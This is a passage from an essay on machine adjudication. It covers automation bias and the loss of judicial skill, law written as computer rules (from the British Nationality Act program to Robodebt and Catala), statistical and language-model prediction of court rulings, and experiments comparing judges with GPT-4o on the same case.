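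Aidid and Alarie answer earlier critics forcefully. They argue that people who praise the richness of legal argument treat lawyers as an elite of decipherers and everyone else as minor participants, and that a court that "experiments" with the law experiments on somebody's liberty or property. They are right that most people take no part in the argument, and a claimant who waits four years for a hearing isn't taking part during the wait. Markou holds that the slow procedures he calls "structured friction" keep law open to revision, but his reasons support hearings, appeals and published judgments much better than they support long waits. He concludes that the singularity promises something that is "no longer law". That conclusion depends on Luhmann's theory of what law is, and many claimants would accept a quick and fair substitute even if it didn't count as law.

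Public argument could also happen earlier. A legislature could require agencies to publish their thresholds and hold hearings on them, much as a council debates a by-law. But this could not replace the test case, in which someone breaks a rule she thinks unjust and asks a court to reconsider it. Lucy points out that if machines gave everyone exact instructions and enforced them immediately, nobody would have room to question or disobey them, which he calls a "game-ender" for law. Such a regime requires far more than an AI judge, including constant monitoring and automatic penalties. An AI judge that heard arguments and gave reasons, with a human appeal court above it, would leave people much more room to contest the law. Software that assists a human judge threatens this mainly when the parties don't know what output the judge received and so cannot answer it.

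### Losing the skill to check the machine

SCL's *The Virtuous Circle* argues that lawyers acquire legal judgement by practising under people who already have it. A junior lawyer learns by drafting an argument and having a senior criticise it, and many judges began as junior lawyers. Thompson expects AI agents to take over the first draft of most legal writing within a year. That would change how lawyers learn even if machines replaced no judges. He cites studies in which AI made people 12 to 32 percent faster at legal tasks and raised law students' productivity by as much as 130 percent. In a Thomson Reuters survey, the share of lawyers whose offices used AI rose from 22 to 40 percent in a year.

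The best experiments on what happens next come from outside the law. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 percent of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded about 20 percent correctly and the most experienced about 45 percent. Even the most experienced radiologists made many errors that they would probably have avoided without the suggestions.

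Relying on AI may also weaken skills that people already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, in colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of patients. The researchers did not assign the doctors at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

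Bastani and colleagues (2025) did use random assignment, with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. One group had an ordinary chatbot, another had a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third had neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the hinting version by 127 percent. On a later exam without either tool, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent worse than the third group, while the hinting version largely avoided this harm.

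School mathematics and scans have correct answers, and a hard case may not, so these numbers don't apply directly to courts. If anything, a judge would find mistakes harder to notice, because a well-written but wrong opinion looks much like a right one. But a supervising judge is useful only if she knows where the machine tends to go wrong. The first judges to supervise such machines would have learned to decide cases without them. Their successors would lack that experience, and a court might discover the problem only after the judges able to recognise it had retired.

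As long as people want to be able to overrule machine judges or take back the work, they need some human judges who can still do it. People often give up skills without harm, and few accountants regret that they can no longer add long columns in their heads. If machines became better than the best judges at every kind of case, an unaided human check would only add errors, and a second machine might check the first more effectively. But two models trained on much the same rulings may share the same mistakes.

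Courts could preserve that ability by reserving a share of cases for judges who work without AI, as airlines have pilots fly by hand. They could also follow Zheng's recommendation to use AI as an "epistemic foil" against which judges test their own reasoning. The Turkish results suggest that this would work best if judges wrote down their views before seeing the model's. But this would save much less time, and saving time is the reason most overworked courts would want AI.

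## What happened when law was written as computer rules

Judges could check a rule-based system more easily than other machines because they could read the rules it followed. Programmers have built enough of these systems to show how well the approach works. In 1977 the American law professor Anthony D'Amato asked whether computers could and should replace judges. He expected that taking unpredictable judgement out of the law would mean fewer disputes, and so fewer judges and lawyers. Smith (1998), in *Machine Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, replied that the question makes sense only if legal language is clear and stable and legal reasoning consists of following rules. Smith, who had founded an AI project at a Canadian law school, thought these assumptions were mistaken and traced them to the philosopher Leibniz, who hoped to resolve disputes with the motto "Let us calculate". By then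 a group in London had already tried writing most of a statute as computer rules.

### A statute as a list of conditions

In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, explain that they chose the act partly because it was fairly self-contained and had no case law yet. They used a form of logic that runs as a program in the language Prolog. Each rule states that something is true if certain conditions are true. In simplified form, section 1(1) of the act becomes:

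A person is a British citizen if

- the person was born in the United Kingdom,
- the birth took place on or after the day the act came into force, and
- on that day of birth, the person's father or mother was a British citizen or was settled in the United Kingdom.

Further rules define "settled" and "parent", and so on, down to plain facts that the program has to ask the user for. In the group's example, a user asks whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program asks when and where he was born and who his father is. If the user types "why", it displays the rule it is trying to satisfy. Once the program has concluded that Peter is a citizen, the user can type "how" to see each step it took. These steps are the reasons that produced the answer.

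Sergot and colleagues' first rule for section 1(1) was wrong because later sections affected what the section meant. Section 47 allowed some children born outside marriage to become legitimate when their parents married, and the act counted a man as the father only of his legitimate children. Whether a man was a child's father could therefore depend on the date, so they had to revise every rule that mentioned a parent. They saw no alternative to this trial and error, arguing that there is no rigorous way to prove that a set of rules matches a statute, just as a mathematician cannot prove the axioms she starts from.

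Section 1(2) was harder. It treats a newborn baby found abandoned in the United Kingdom as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog normally treats whatever it cannot prove as false. This usually works well for exceptions, since a person who can't be shown to fall under an exception probably doesn't. But if the parents are unknown, the program cannot prove that either was British, so it would conclude that neither was and deny the baby citizenship, which is the opposite of what Parliament intended. The group solved this by making the program require positive evidence that neither parent qualified. They also noticed that the act didn't say what should happen if the parents turned up later and neither qualified.

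Some conditions could not be reduced to facts because the act uses phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining them. The program assumed that these conditions were met and gave a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". Where the Home Secretary could extend a time limit in special circumstances, the group wrote one rule for the ordinary limit and another that applied only if the minister chose to extend it. Both times the program left the decision to a person, which Hart said is necessary when the rules do not settle a question.

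Sergot and colleagues stressed that they had tried only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, not to simulate legal reasoning. They found less ambiguity than they expected, and vague terms appeared only at the lowest level of detail. This is good evidence that a large part of some statutes can be written as code. It is weak evidence of how the code would perform in an office with real applicants, because the group tested it on a limited number of cases and had about 150 of its roughly 500 rules running by the end of 1983.

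### A program that argued but did not decide

A statute states its conditions, but in a dispute that depends on precedent, someone must first work out what the earlier cases have in common. Kevin Ashley's HYPO did this for trade secret law by describing each case through features that tend to help one side, such as whether the owner took security measures.

In an invented dispute, a paint company sues a rival that hired its chemist. The company made its staff sign secrecy agreements, and the rival paid the chemist to bring the formula. Both facts help the company, but it had also shown the formula to five suppliers, which helps the rival. In one precedent, an owner who had secrecy agreements but had told outsiders won. In a second, an owner who had told outsiders lost, and the case had no other relevant feature. HYPO would rank the first precedent as closer because it shares both features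 with the new case, while the second shares only the disclosure to outsiders. The company would therefore cite the first.

HYPO could then generate arguments for the rival, such as that the owner in the first precedent had told only two outsiders, or that the rival had won in a third precedent where a rival had paid an employee and the owner had told outsiders. It could also generate a reply for the company. The first and third precedents each share a feature with the new case that the other lacks, so neither is closer by HYPO's test. The program would set out the arguments and stop there, which Ashley thought was right. Sunstein quotes him as saying that a theory of arguing from precedent should describe how persuasive the arguments are, and not try to explain what the right answer is.

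Sunstein's objection that a precedent is close only in light of a principle applies here, as it did in the case of the sacked co-pilot. In the paint case, secrecy agreements might count because they show that the company tried to protect its secret. If so, telling five suppliers undoes much of their effect. Or they might count because the chemist broke a promise, in which case telling the suppliers doesn't matter. Both principles fit the precedents, but the second is much better for the company.

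Sunstein himself stated some of the objection's limits. Sometimes no sensible principle can separate two cases. If an employer may not sack a worker for helping the authorities investigate drug use, it may not sack one for helping them investigate tax fraud, and he thought a good program should be able to settle the second case from the first. He also accepted that listing the relevant features and ordering them by importance was a step towards finding principles. But Ashley himself had taken that step when he decided which features HYPO would record. If he had left out payments to employees, HYPO could not have produced the argument that the rival had bribed the chemist, however many precedents it held.

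### Fifty-two ways to enforce a speed limit

A speed limit seems to need no principles, since a car is either over the limit or not. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* by asking 52 computer science students at the US military academy at West Point to write a program that issued mock speeding tickets. The students had two weeks and were given the speed records of a Toyota Prius and a matching list of speed limits.

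Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes an experiment in which groups received different instructions. One had to implement the letter of the law, and another received a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) explains that there was also a choice between following the letter of the law and following its intent, which might mean tolerating small violations.

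According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, some programs issued no tickets for the journey, which lasted about an hour, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. Some students, especially those following the letter of the law, found that their programs punished the driver far more often than a police officer would. When the researchers asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, only one said yes, and only if he or she could add a secret exemption.

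For example, a car's computer might record its speed every second on a road with a limit of 60 miles per hour. The car travels at 62 for five minutes, drops to 60 for one second, and then travels at 62 for another five minutes. A program that treats each reading above the limit as an offence issues 600 tickets. One that treats each unbroken stretch of speeding as an offence issues two, and one that allows a margin of five miles per hour issues none. All three calculate correctly, and the speed limit alone doesn't determine which is right, because the people who set it probably never imagined that anyone would measure a driver's speed every second.

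The students had no legal training, but legally trained people also produced different versions when they turned parts of Australia's copyright statute into code, unless they first agreed on the meaning of key terms. This finding comes from a 2021 study by Witt and colleagues, cited in Bae (2026), *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*. Agreeing on definitions solves the practical problem, but whoever writes them is then making part of the law. Shay and her co-authors recommended that a public body set standards for automated enforcement and that the code be open to inspection.

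A speeding program may be wrong about the law, for instance by counting one offence as 600. It may also be right about the law and still too strict, because people have always relied on the police to overlook small violations. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) address this second problem in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*. They argue that when an agency automates one part of enforcement, such as detection, it should preserve human judgement in another, such as punishment. They are right that legislators often assume some leniency when they set penalties. But an officer who lets one driver off may fine the next for the same speed, whereas a published margin above the limit treats both alike. The drawback is that drivers soon regard the margin as the real limit.

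### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a simple calculation to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Benefits depended on the income people reported each fortnight, and the program compared those reports with the annual income recorded by the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the program divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and used the result to calculate what the person should have received.

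An example with invented figures shows the flaw. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, and each dollar a claimant earns above $100 a fortnight reduces it by 50 cents. Mia works for the first 13 fortnights of the year, earns $2,000 in each and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights and correctly claims $500 in each. She has received $6,500 and owes nothing.

The tax office records $26,000 for the year. The program divides this evenly over 26 fortnights, so it treats Mia as having earned $1,000 a fortnight while she was unemployed. On that basis, her benefit should have fallen by half of $900, or $450, each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the program calculates that she was overpaid $5,850.

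Averaging can also go wrong for someone who claims all year. A casual worker who alternates between earning nothing one fortnight and $1,600 the next is entitled to $500 and then nothing, or $6,500 over the year. The program averages the earnings to $800 a fortnight, cuts each payment by $350 and calculates that the worker should have received only $3,900, a false debt of $2,600. Averaging creates no false debt for a worker who earns exactly $800 every fortnight, so the method worked best for people with steady jobs and worst for those with irregular work, who are more likely to need benefits.

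The rule was clear, unlike "good character". Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the program applied a different rule. Mia could clear her name by producing old payslips, but that meant the government no longer had to prove the debt. The foundling rule in the British Nationality Act also told officials what to assume when evidence was missing, but Parliament had written that assumption into the statute, and it protected the baby. No Australian statute authorised officials to assume that people had earned their income evenly. Linna and Linna warn that a system which decides on weak evidence without applying the burden of proof correctly would bypass "a cornerstone of procedural justice", and Robodebt did this using simple division.

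In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement with the victims. The judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. Better software would not have helped, since the people in charge had been told that the rule was probably unlawful. But automation greatly increased the damage, because a program repeats Mia's mistake for everyone, while a clerk would make it only in the files she handles.

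### What explicit rules do well

Consistency is also the main advantage of explicit rules, if the rules are correct. Officials can test a rule on thousands of invented people before it takes effect and correct an error for everyone by changing one line. When Sergot and colleagues showed their program to Home Office officials who had helped draft the act, the officials saw that it could help with drafting too. A program can also show how much a disputed reading affects the outcome. Bae cites Coppola (2026), who encoded competing interpretations of Italian electoral law and found that the same votes elected different members of parliament depending on the interpretation.

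Tax and benefit law suits this approach well because most of its conditions are amounts and dates. A rebuilt version of France's income tax program passed all 476 usable tests that the tax authority's lawyers had written for 2018. Merigoux and colleagues encoded French family benefits in Catala, a programming language designed for statutes. Their program matched the official calculator and revealed that another public program had left out a rule.

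These successes depend on lawyers being able to read the code. *Catala* (2021) reports that in French agencies lawyers write a specification for programmers, who often don't go back to the statute, so anything the lawyers leave out is likely to be missing from the program. The designers of the Catala language tested whether students could compare its code with the law it encodes. After a two-hour course, seven students said they could certify that a piece of code matched the law exactly, but only two of them found the mistake it contained. *Catala* describes this result as very encouraging for such a short course, but in practice a missed mistake could lead to a claimant receiving the wrong benefit payments.

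A program can also score well on a test despite being wrong if the person who wrote the test answers misread the statute in the same way as the programmer. Bae tried to avoid this by comparing hand-written rules with records made by other people, using 10,901 annual statements in which listed Korean companies disclosed whether they were small or medium enterprises. That status affects a company's taxes, access to finance and chances of winning public contracts. New revenue ceilings took effect in 2015, but a clause in the amending decree let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Including that clause raised agreement with the statements from between 83 and 86 percent to about 90 percent. A program that used only the main text of the law would have taken away many companies' status three years early.

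Lawyers disagree about whether these companies then got a further three-year grace period. Bae thought they did not. In the 189 instances where the two readings gave different answers, the companies' own statements supported Bae's reading 130 times and the other reading 59 times. This is useful evidence of how people applied the law, but it can't settle what the law was, because the statements were split and the companies might have been wrong.

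### Adding a language model

Language models can now do much of the translating that Sadri did by hand. This removes a serious obstacle, because experts are expensive and statutes change constantly, but someone still has to choose how to read the law. Bae had four language models write rules for the Korean law and gave them different selections of the legal text. No selection was best for all four. Giving a model the right provisions helped more when Bae graded its rules against Bae's own reading than against the companies' records, although this was partly due to how the comparison worked. A model can therefore seem to understand the law better than it does because it agrees with the person grading it.

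Disagreement between models can be useful, however. Bae describes a study by Vernie and Grabmair (2026) in which several language models turned the same European legal provisions into formal rules, and a program then searched for facts on which the versions gave different answers. If one version allowed a bicycle in the park and another did not, the search would find the conflict before a real case arose, and lawmakers could decide the question openly. The search would miss any case that all the models got wrong in the same way.

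A program with fixed rules can also use a language model to judge the terms that the rules leave open. The nationality program could ask a model to read an applicant's file and say whether she was of good character. The program could then give a complete answer where Sergot and colleagues had to give a qualified one. The logic would still guarantee that the conclusion followed from the conditions, but not that the applicant's character was good.

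Using a model to make findings and a program to apply the rules has an advantage over having a model write the whole judgment. Afrouzi worried that a machine's stated reasons might have nothing to do with its ruling. Here, if the applicant shows that the finding about her character was wrong, the conclusion has to change, because the program derived it from that finding. Afrouzi's worry still applies to the finding itself, since the reasons the model gives for it may not be what produced it. But the dispute is narrower, and a person reviewing the case would know to examine that finding.

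Encoding a law as rules helps less when more of its cases depend on an open term. German hospitals may perform certain demanding treatments only if they expect to reach a minimum number, and health insurers can reject a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Bae could encode the minimum numbers but not the doubts. Over the four years of decisions that Bae examined, the share of hospitals below the minimum that could continue rose from 34 to 64 percent. A program that applied only the minimum numbers would have stopped all of them from continuing. If a language model assessed the doubts, the program would still look rule-based, but the language model would decide the cases of hospitals near the minimum.

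## How well statistics predict court rulings

A statistical predictor needs enough past decisions to learn from, but it doesn't need a definition of a "justified" doubt about a hospital's forecast, and nobody could list every such doubt in advance. The approach dates from 1957, when the political scientist Fred Kort turned the facts of some decided US Supreme Court cases into numbers and used a formula to predict the results of others, according to *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020).

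### Six facts against 83 experts

The best-known test covered the Supreme Court term that began in October 2002. Before the justices heard argument in each case, a team of political scientists and lawyers collected two kinds of forecast of whether the court would affirm or reverse the ruling under appeal, one from a simple statistical model and one from legal experts. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) describes the model, which used only six facts about a case: the region it came from, the area of law, the type of party on each side, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the party appealing claimed that a law or practice was unconstitutional. The team used the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided to build decision trees, which are sequences of simple questions that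 end in a forecast.

The experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for Supreme Court justices. They could read the briefs and anything else they liked. The model correctly predicted the outcomes of 75 percent of the 68 cases, while the experts got 59.1 percent of their outcome forecasts right. The experts did slightly better on individual votes, with 67.9 percent correct compared with the model's 66.7 percent. The model did better on outcomes largely because it was much better at predicting the justices in the centre, especially Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case.

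One term is a small sample. If each case counts once and the experts' majority view counts as their forecast, they were right in about 66 percent of the cases where most of them agreed. The remaining gap between the experts and the statistical model could easily be luck. In *What's Law Got to Do With It?* (2004), the legal scholar Suzanna Sherry doubted that the results showed anything.

Ruger and colleagues (2004) report in *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* that the model did particularly well in cases about economic activity, and the experts did particularly well in cases about the powers of courts. In one case about the powers of courts, the question was whether the wording of a statute stopped an employer from moving a worker's claim from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that all nine justices would affirm, but the model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

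Two cases about the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan had the same six characteristics, so the model predicted that O'Connor would vote to reverse in both. She voted to uphold the law school's policy, which considered each applicant individually, but against the undergraduate policy, which gave minority applicants automatic points. The model could not have been right both times, because its six characteristics did not include the difference that mattered to her.

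### Always guess "reverse"

A score of 75 percent should be compared with the score from always guessing that the Supreme Court will overturn the ruling, not with a coin toss. The Court chooses most of its cases, and in recent decades it has overturned most of the rulings it reviewed. *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) puts the figure at 63 percent of cases over 35 terms.

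In 100 such cases, always guessing "reverse" would be right 63 times. Suppose a program correctly predicts 55 of the 63 reversals and 15 of the 37 affirmances. It is right 70 percent of the time, but that is only seven cases better than that guess, and it misses more than half of the affirmances. If the 2002 term was typical, always guessing "reverse" would have beaten the experts, and the model's lead over that strategy was 12 points, compared with 25 over a coin flip.

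The best guess also changes over time. Between 1816 and 2015 the court reversed in only about 40 percent of some 28,000 cases, so "affirm" would have been the better guess over the whole period. Katz and colleagues therefore compared their program with always guessing the more common result of the previous ten terms. The program was a random forest, which combines the forecasts of many decision trees that each learn from a random part of the data. They updated it every term and gave it only information available before each ruling.

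The program got 70.2 percent of cases right, and the guesser got 67.5 percent. With so many cases, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is fewer than three extra cases in every hundred. The program also did worse relative to the simple guessers after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005. Its main achievement was that it worked across two centuries of changing judges, which the 2002 model could not do because it was built around nine particular judges.

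A good overall score can also hide a failure on one kind of ruling. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2023) reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed rulings and false alarms. A leading model scored 75 on rulings that extended the scope of the law but only 10, worse than random guessing, on rulings that narrowed it. A redesigned model still scored only 24 on the narrowing rulings. Such a program would be almost useless to a lawyer who defends governments against human rights claims.

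### Facts written by the court

*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016), the study that did most to popularise the field, used the words of judgments instead of a few coded facts. It covered 584 cases about inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. The researchers removed the part of each judgment that announced the result. Their program counted common words and phrases, grouped them into topics, and learned which ones went with a finding that a state had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It was right 79 percent of the time. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, because the team had chosen equal numbers of violations and non-violations.

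Using equal numbers of winning and losing cases makes the comparison fair but doesn't reflect the court's real workload. In 2015 the court threw out about 83,700 applications and gave 891 judgments on the merits. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 applicants eventually win, and a program correctly predicts the outcome for 79 percent of winners and the same share of losers. It would correctly identify 16 winners but also predict a win for 206 of the 980 losers, so an applicant predicted to win would have only a 7 percent chance of winning.

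A more serious problem is that the court itself wrote the account of the circumstances of the case, which was the best single section for predicting the outcome. Aletras and colleagues, who had no access to the applications, acknowledged that judges might have tailored the facts to the outcome. They thought the risk was limited because the Strasbourg court mostly adopts facts that national courts have already found and that the parties rarely dispute.

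Aletras and colleagues also suggested that their results support legal realism, since the facts predicted rulings better than the sections on law did. This doesn't follow. Every case about inhuman treatment applies the same article of the Convention, so the facts would account for different rulings even if judges followed the rules mechanically. Aletras and colleagues cautioned that a sophisticated formalist could accept their findings.

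In *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right* (2023), Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. They concluded that only about 7 percent did so, according to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024). Most of the others sorted cases by outcome using text that existed only because the court had already decided, and some programs were given the verdict itself. In an earlier study, Medvedeva and colleagues trained a program on documents that the Strasbourg court published before judgment, and its performance fell.

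Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They tested how well programs could predict from short summaries whether a claim won, lost or ended some other way. The best program had an F1 score of 62, averaged over the three outcomes. Two law PhD students specialising in employment law scored about 51 with the same summaries. A program trained on only 200 phrases that seemed to give the result away, such as "claimant failed to", scored 56, which was still higher than the students' score.

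When the team removed those phrases and retrained the program, it scored 61.6, almost as high as before. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments contain useful information besides the giveaways. That is probably right, but a language model had picked out the 200 phrases, and a law professor who checked a sample agreed with it on only 53 percent, so some giveaways may have survived. Removing phrases also leaves in place the judge's choice of facts, which could reveal the result by itself. A judge who has decided that an employer sacked a warehouse worker for reporting a safety problem will describe his reports in detail, whereas one who has decided that he was sacked for being late will describe his timekeeping.

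### Forecasts from unfinished cases

A real forecast uses only what was on file at the time. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) made such forecasts for American civil cases. They used 102,721 cases from courts in 12 states, with 835,190 filings and orders. A language model read each document and answered fixed questions about it, such as what the claimant wanted and which motions were pending. The team found the most similar earlier cases and added the records of the judge and the law firms. After each filing, their program estimated the chances that the claimant would win, lose or settle. They trained it on the earliest 80 percent of cases and tested it on the rest.

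The forecasts were right 61 percent of the time. Claimants lost 44 percent of all the cases, so always guessing "loss" would have been right about that often, though the comparison is inexact because long cases produce more forecasts. When the program gave a win or a loss a probability above 90 percent, it was right 95 to 97 percent of the time. Accident and injury claims were the easiest to predict, and business and intellectual property disputes were among the hardest. Longer cases were harder to predict from the outset, and after allowing for length, forecasts did not become more certain as documents accumulated.

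Lera and colleagues call a case "hard" when nobody can confidently forecast its outcome, but such a case need not be hard in Hart's sense. A claim over an unpaid invoice may be unpredictable only because nobody knows whether the debtor will settle, while the ruling on an open constitutional question may be easy to predict for someone who knows how the judges usually vote. The 39 percent error rate therefore doesn't measure how often the law gives no answer.

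Language models can also predict rulings directly. *Judge AI* mentions a study in which three successive OpenAI models predicted rulings on breaches of fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that company directors and trustees owe, with 27, 73 and 78 percent accuracy. It also warns that models may have been trained on published cases, including their outcomes. A fair test would use only cases decided after a model's training ended, but that date is hard to establish. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model may have information from a few months after the date its developer gives.

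Language models can do much worse at forecasting outcomes that were decided after their training data ends. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), a study outside law, tested four language models on whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. On trials whose outcome became final after GPT-5.5's training cutoff, Claude's score fell from about 0.90 to 0.72 and GPT-5.5's from about 0.84 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Memory of the earlier outcomes may not explain the whole fall, because the later trials may have been harder to predict. A basic decision tree, which had no memory of news reports, scored only 0.57 on them.

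*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) found no sign that models were more accurate on court rulings they could have seen in training. This is mildly reassuring, although only two of its models had published training cutoffs early enough that every 2025 decision was new to them. The models were also reading decisions that courts had already written, so the result is weak evidence about how well they would forecast a pending case.

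### What a forecast is good for

Lawyers routinely predict rulings when they advise clients. Lera and colleagues cite research showing that litigants and their lawyers tend to be overconfident about their own cases, so an outside forecast could help both sides. A dismissed worker who learns that nine in ten claims like hers fail may accept a modest offer and save a year of legal fees. To decide what to accept, she would also need to know how much she might win. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for predicting damages awards at the European Court of Human Rights. Eliot raises the concern that only wealthy litigants may be able to afford the best predictions, which would widen the advantage they already have.

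Courts could use forecasts to manage their work. Aletras and colleagues suggest that the European Court of Human Rights could give priority to cases where a violation looks very likely. People whose complaints resemble earlier successful ones would wait less, but those with a new kind of complaint might wait longer.

Forecasts could also expose inconsistency between judges. Suppose a program gives a claimant a 60 percent chance of winning before one judge and 30 percent before another, with the same documents on file. If the court assigns cases at random, so that neither judge gets stronger claims, the difference is a good reason to compare their rulings. The difference doesn't show which judge is right, and both may be wrong.

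Eliot quotes an example that illustrates Afrouzi's point that even an accurate forecast is not a reason for a ruling. An imaginary lawyer has discovered that a judge favours claimants 84 percent of the time after eating breakfast at McDonald's, and defendants 90 percent of the time after eating breakfast at Dunkin' Donuts. After seeing the judge at McDonald's one morning, the lawyer argues that sound statistics require a ruling for his client, the claimant.

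High accuracy also can't show how a program reached its result. A program that applied the statute and the precedents would score well, but one that used only the judge's habits might too. *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes* examines an extreme version of the second approach. It tests whether an algorithm with no information about the law or the case could replace a justice by using the other justices' votes and the court's voting record. Katz and colleagues point out that this method requires knowing some of the votes in the case already, so it can't predict a ruling in advance. Even if the algorithm matched the missing justice's vote every time, that would not show that it understood the case.

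### When courts follow forecasts of themselves

Forecasts can change the rulings they predict. Suppose a program agrees with judges in 70 of every 100 cases when they haven't seen its forecasts. The court then starts showing judges the forecasts, and they follow them in half of the 30 cases where they would have disagreed. The program now agrees with the judges in 85 cases. Its developers could report that accuracy had risen by 15 percentage points, although the forecasts were only as good as before. If they train the next version on these rulings, 15 of every 100 will be rulings that judges would not have reached on their own, but the program will be trained as if they were.

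Forecasts could become self-fulfilling through litigants' choices, without influencing judges. If a program gives a certain kind of claim a 10 percent chance of winning, lawyers will turn such claims away, and the few people who still bring them may have no lawyer and argue them badly. Their losses then confirm the forecast, even if a well-argued claim would have won.

A forecast can sometimes influence a judge for the better. A judge who learns that nearly all her colleagues would award the claimant compensation may realise that she has overlooked a precedent. But she can learn more from the precedent itself than from the percentage, and she can check whether it applies. If there is no such precedent, she would know only what other judges were likely to do, and they might be looking at the same forecast.

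A court could measure how much the forecasts influence judges by hiding them in a random tenth of cases. If the forecasts matched the rulings in 85 percent of cases where judges saw them and 70 percent of cases where they did not, the 15-point difference would measure the program's influence rather than its accuracy. The test would work only while judges were still deciding some cases without the program. It would also miss the claims that forecasts had discouraged people from bringing.

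## Experiments that gave judges and language models the same case

Random assignment can also show what influences judges besides a program's forecasts. Researchers give a group of judges the same case, change a detail for some of them, chosen at random, and compare the rulings. They can run the same experiment on a language model by giving it the same case papers. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, have run two such experiments.

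### A war-crimes appeal

*Judge AI* uses an appeal from the tribunal that tried war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army's general staff, had supported the Bosnian Serb army while it attacked Muslim civilians. Trial judges convicted him in 2011 of aiding its crimes. Appeal judges overturned the conviction in 2013 because prosecutors had not shown that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. The tribunal's decisions conflict on whether the law requires such proof.

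In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) based an experiment on the appeal, giving 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to uphold or reverse the conviction. Each judge received a statement of agreed facts, both sides' arguments, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision.

The experiment varied the defendant and the earlier decision. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The earlier decision held either that prosecutors must prove specific direction, which favoured reversing the conviction, or that they need not, which favoured upholding it. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions of the case.

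A strict formalist would follow the precedent whoever the defendant was, while a judge moved by sympathy would be more willing to reverse Horvat's conviction. The most informative version of the case is therefore the one in which Horvat appeals and the precedent goes against him. Law professors surveyed by Spamann and Klöhn predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. But the precedent had no detectable effect, while the judges' rates of upholding the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants.

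Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 students at elite American law schools. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports the opposite result, that the precedent strongly affected the students and sympathy did not.

Posner and Saran gave each of the four versions of the case to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. Spamann and Klöhn corrected three of the judges' votes because those judges had voted to reverse but written reasons for upholding, and the table uses the corrected votes.

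| Defendant | Earlier decision favoured | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remorseful | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unrepentant | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Remorseful | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unrepentant | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The biggest gap is in the first row, where GPT-4o always upheld Horvat's conviction and most judges reversed it. But judging by the percentages, this row contains only ten judges, four of whom upheld, and each of the other rows contains between six and eight. If one judge had decided differently, a row's percentage would have changed by ten points or more. Chance may also explain why the judges upheld the conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversing it (86 percent) than when it favoured upholding it (65 percent).

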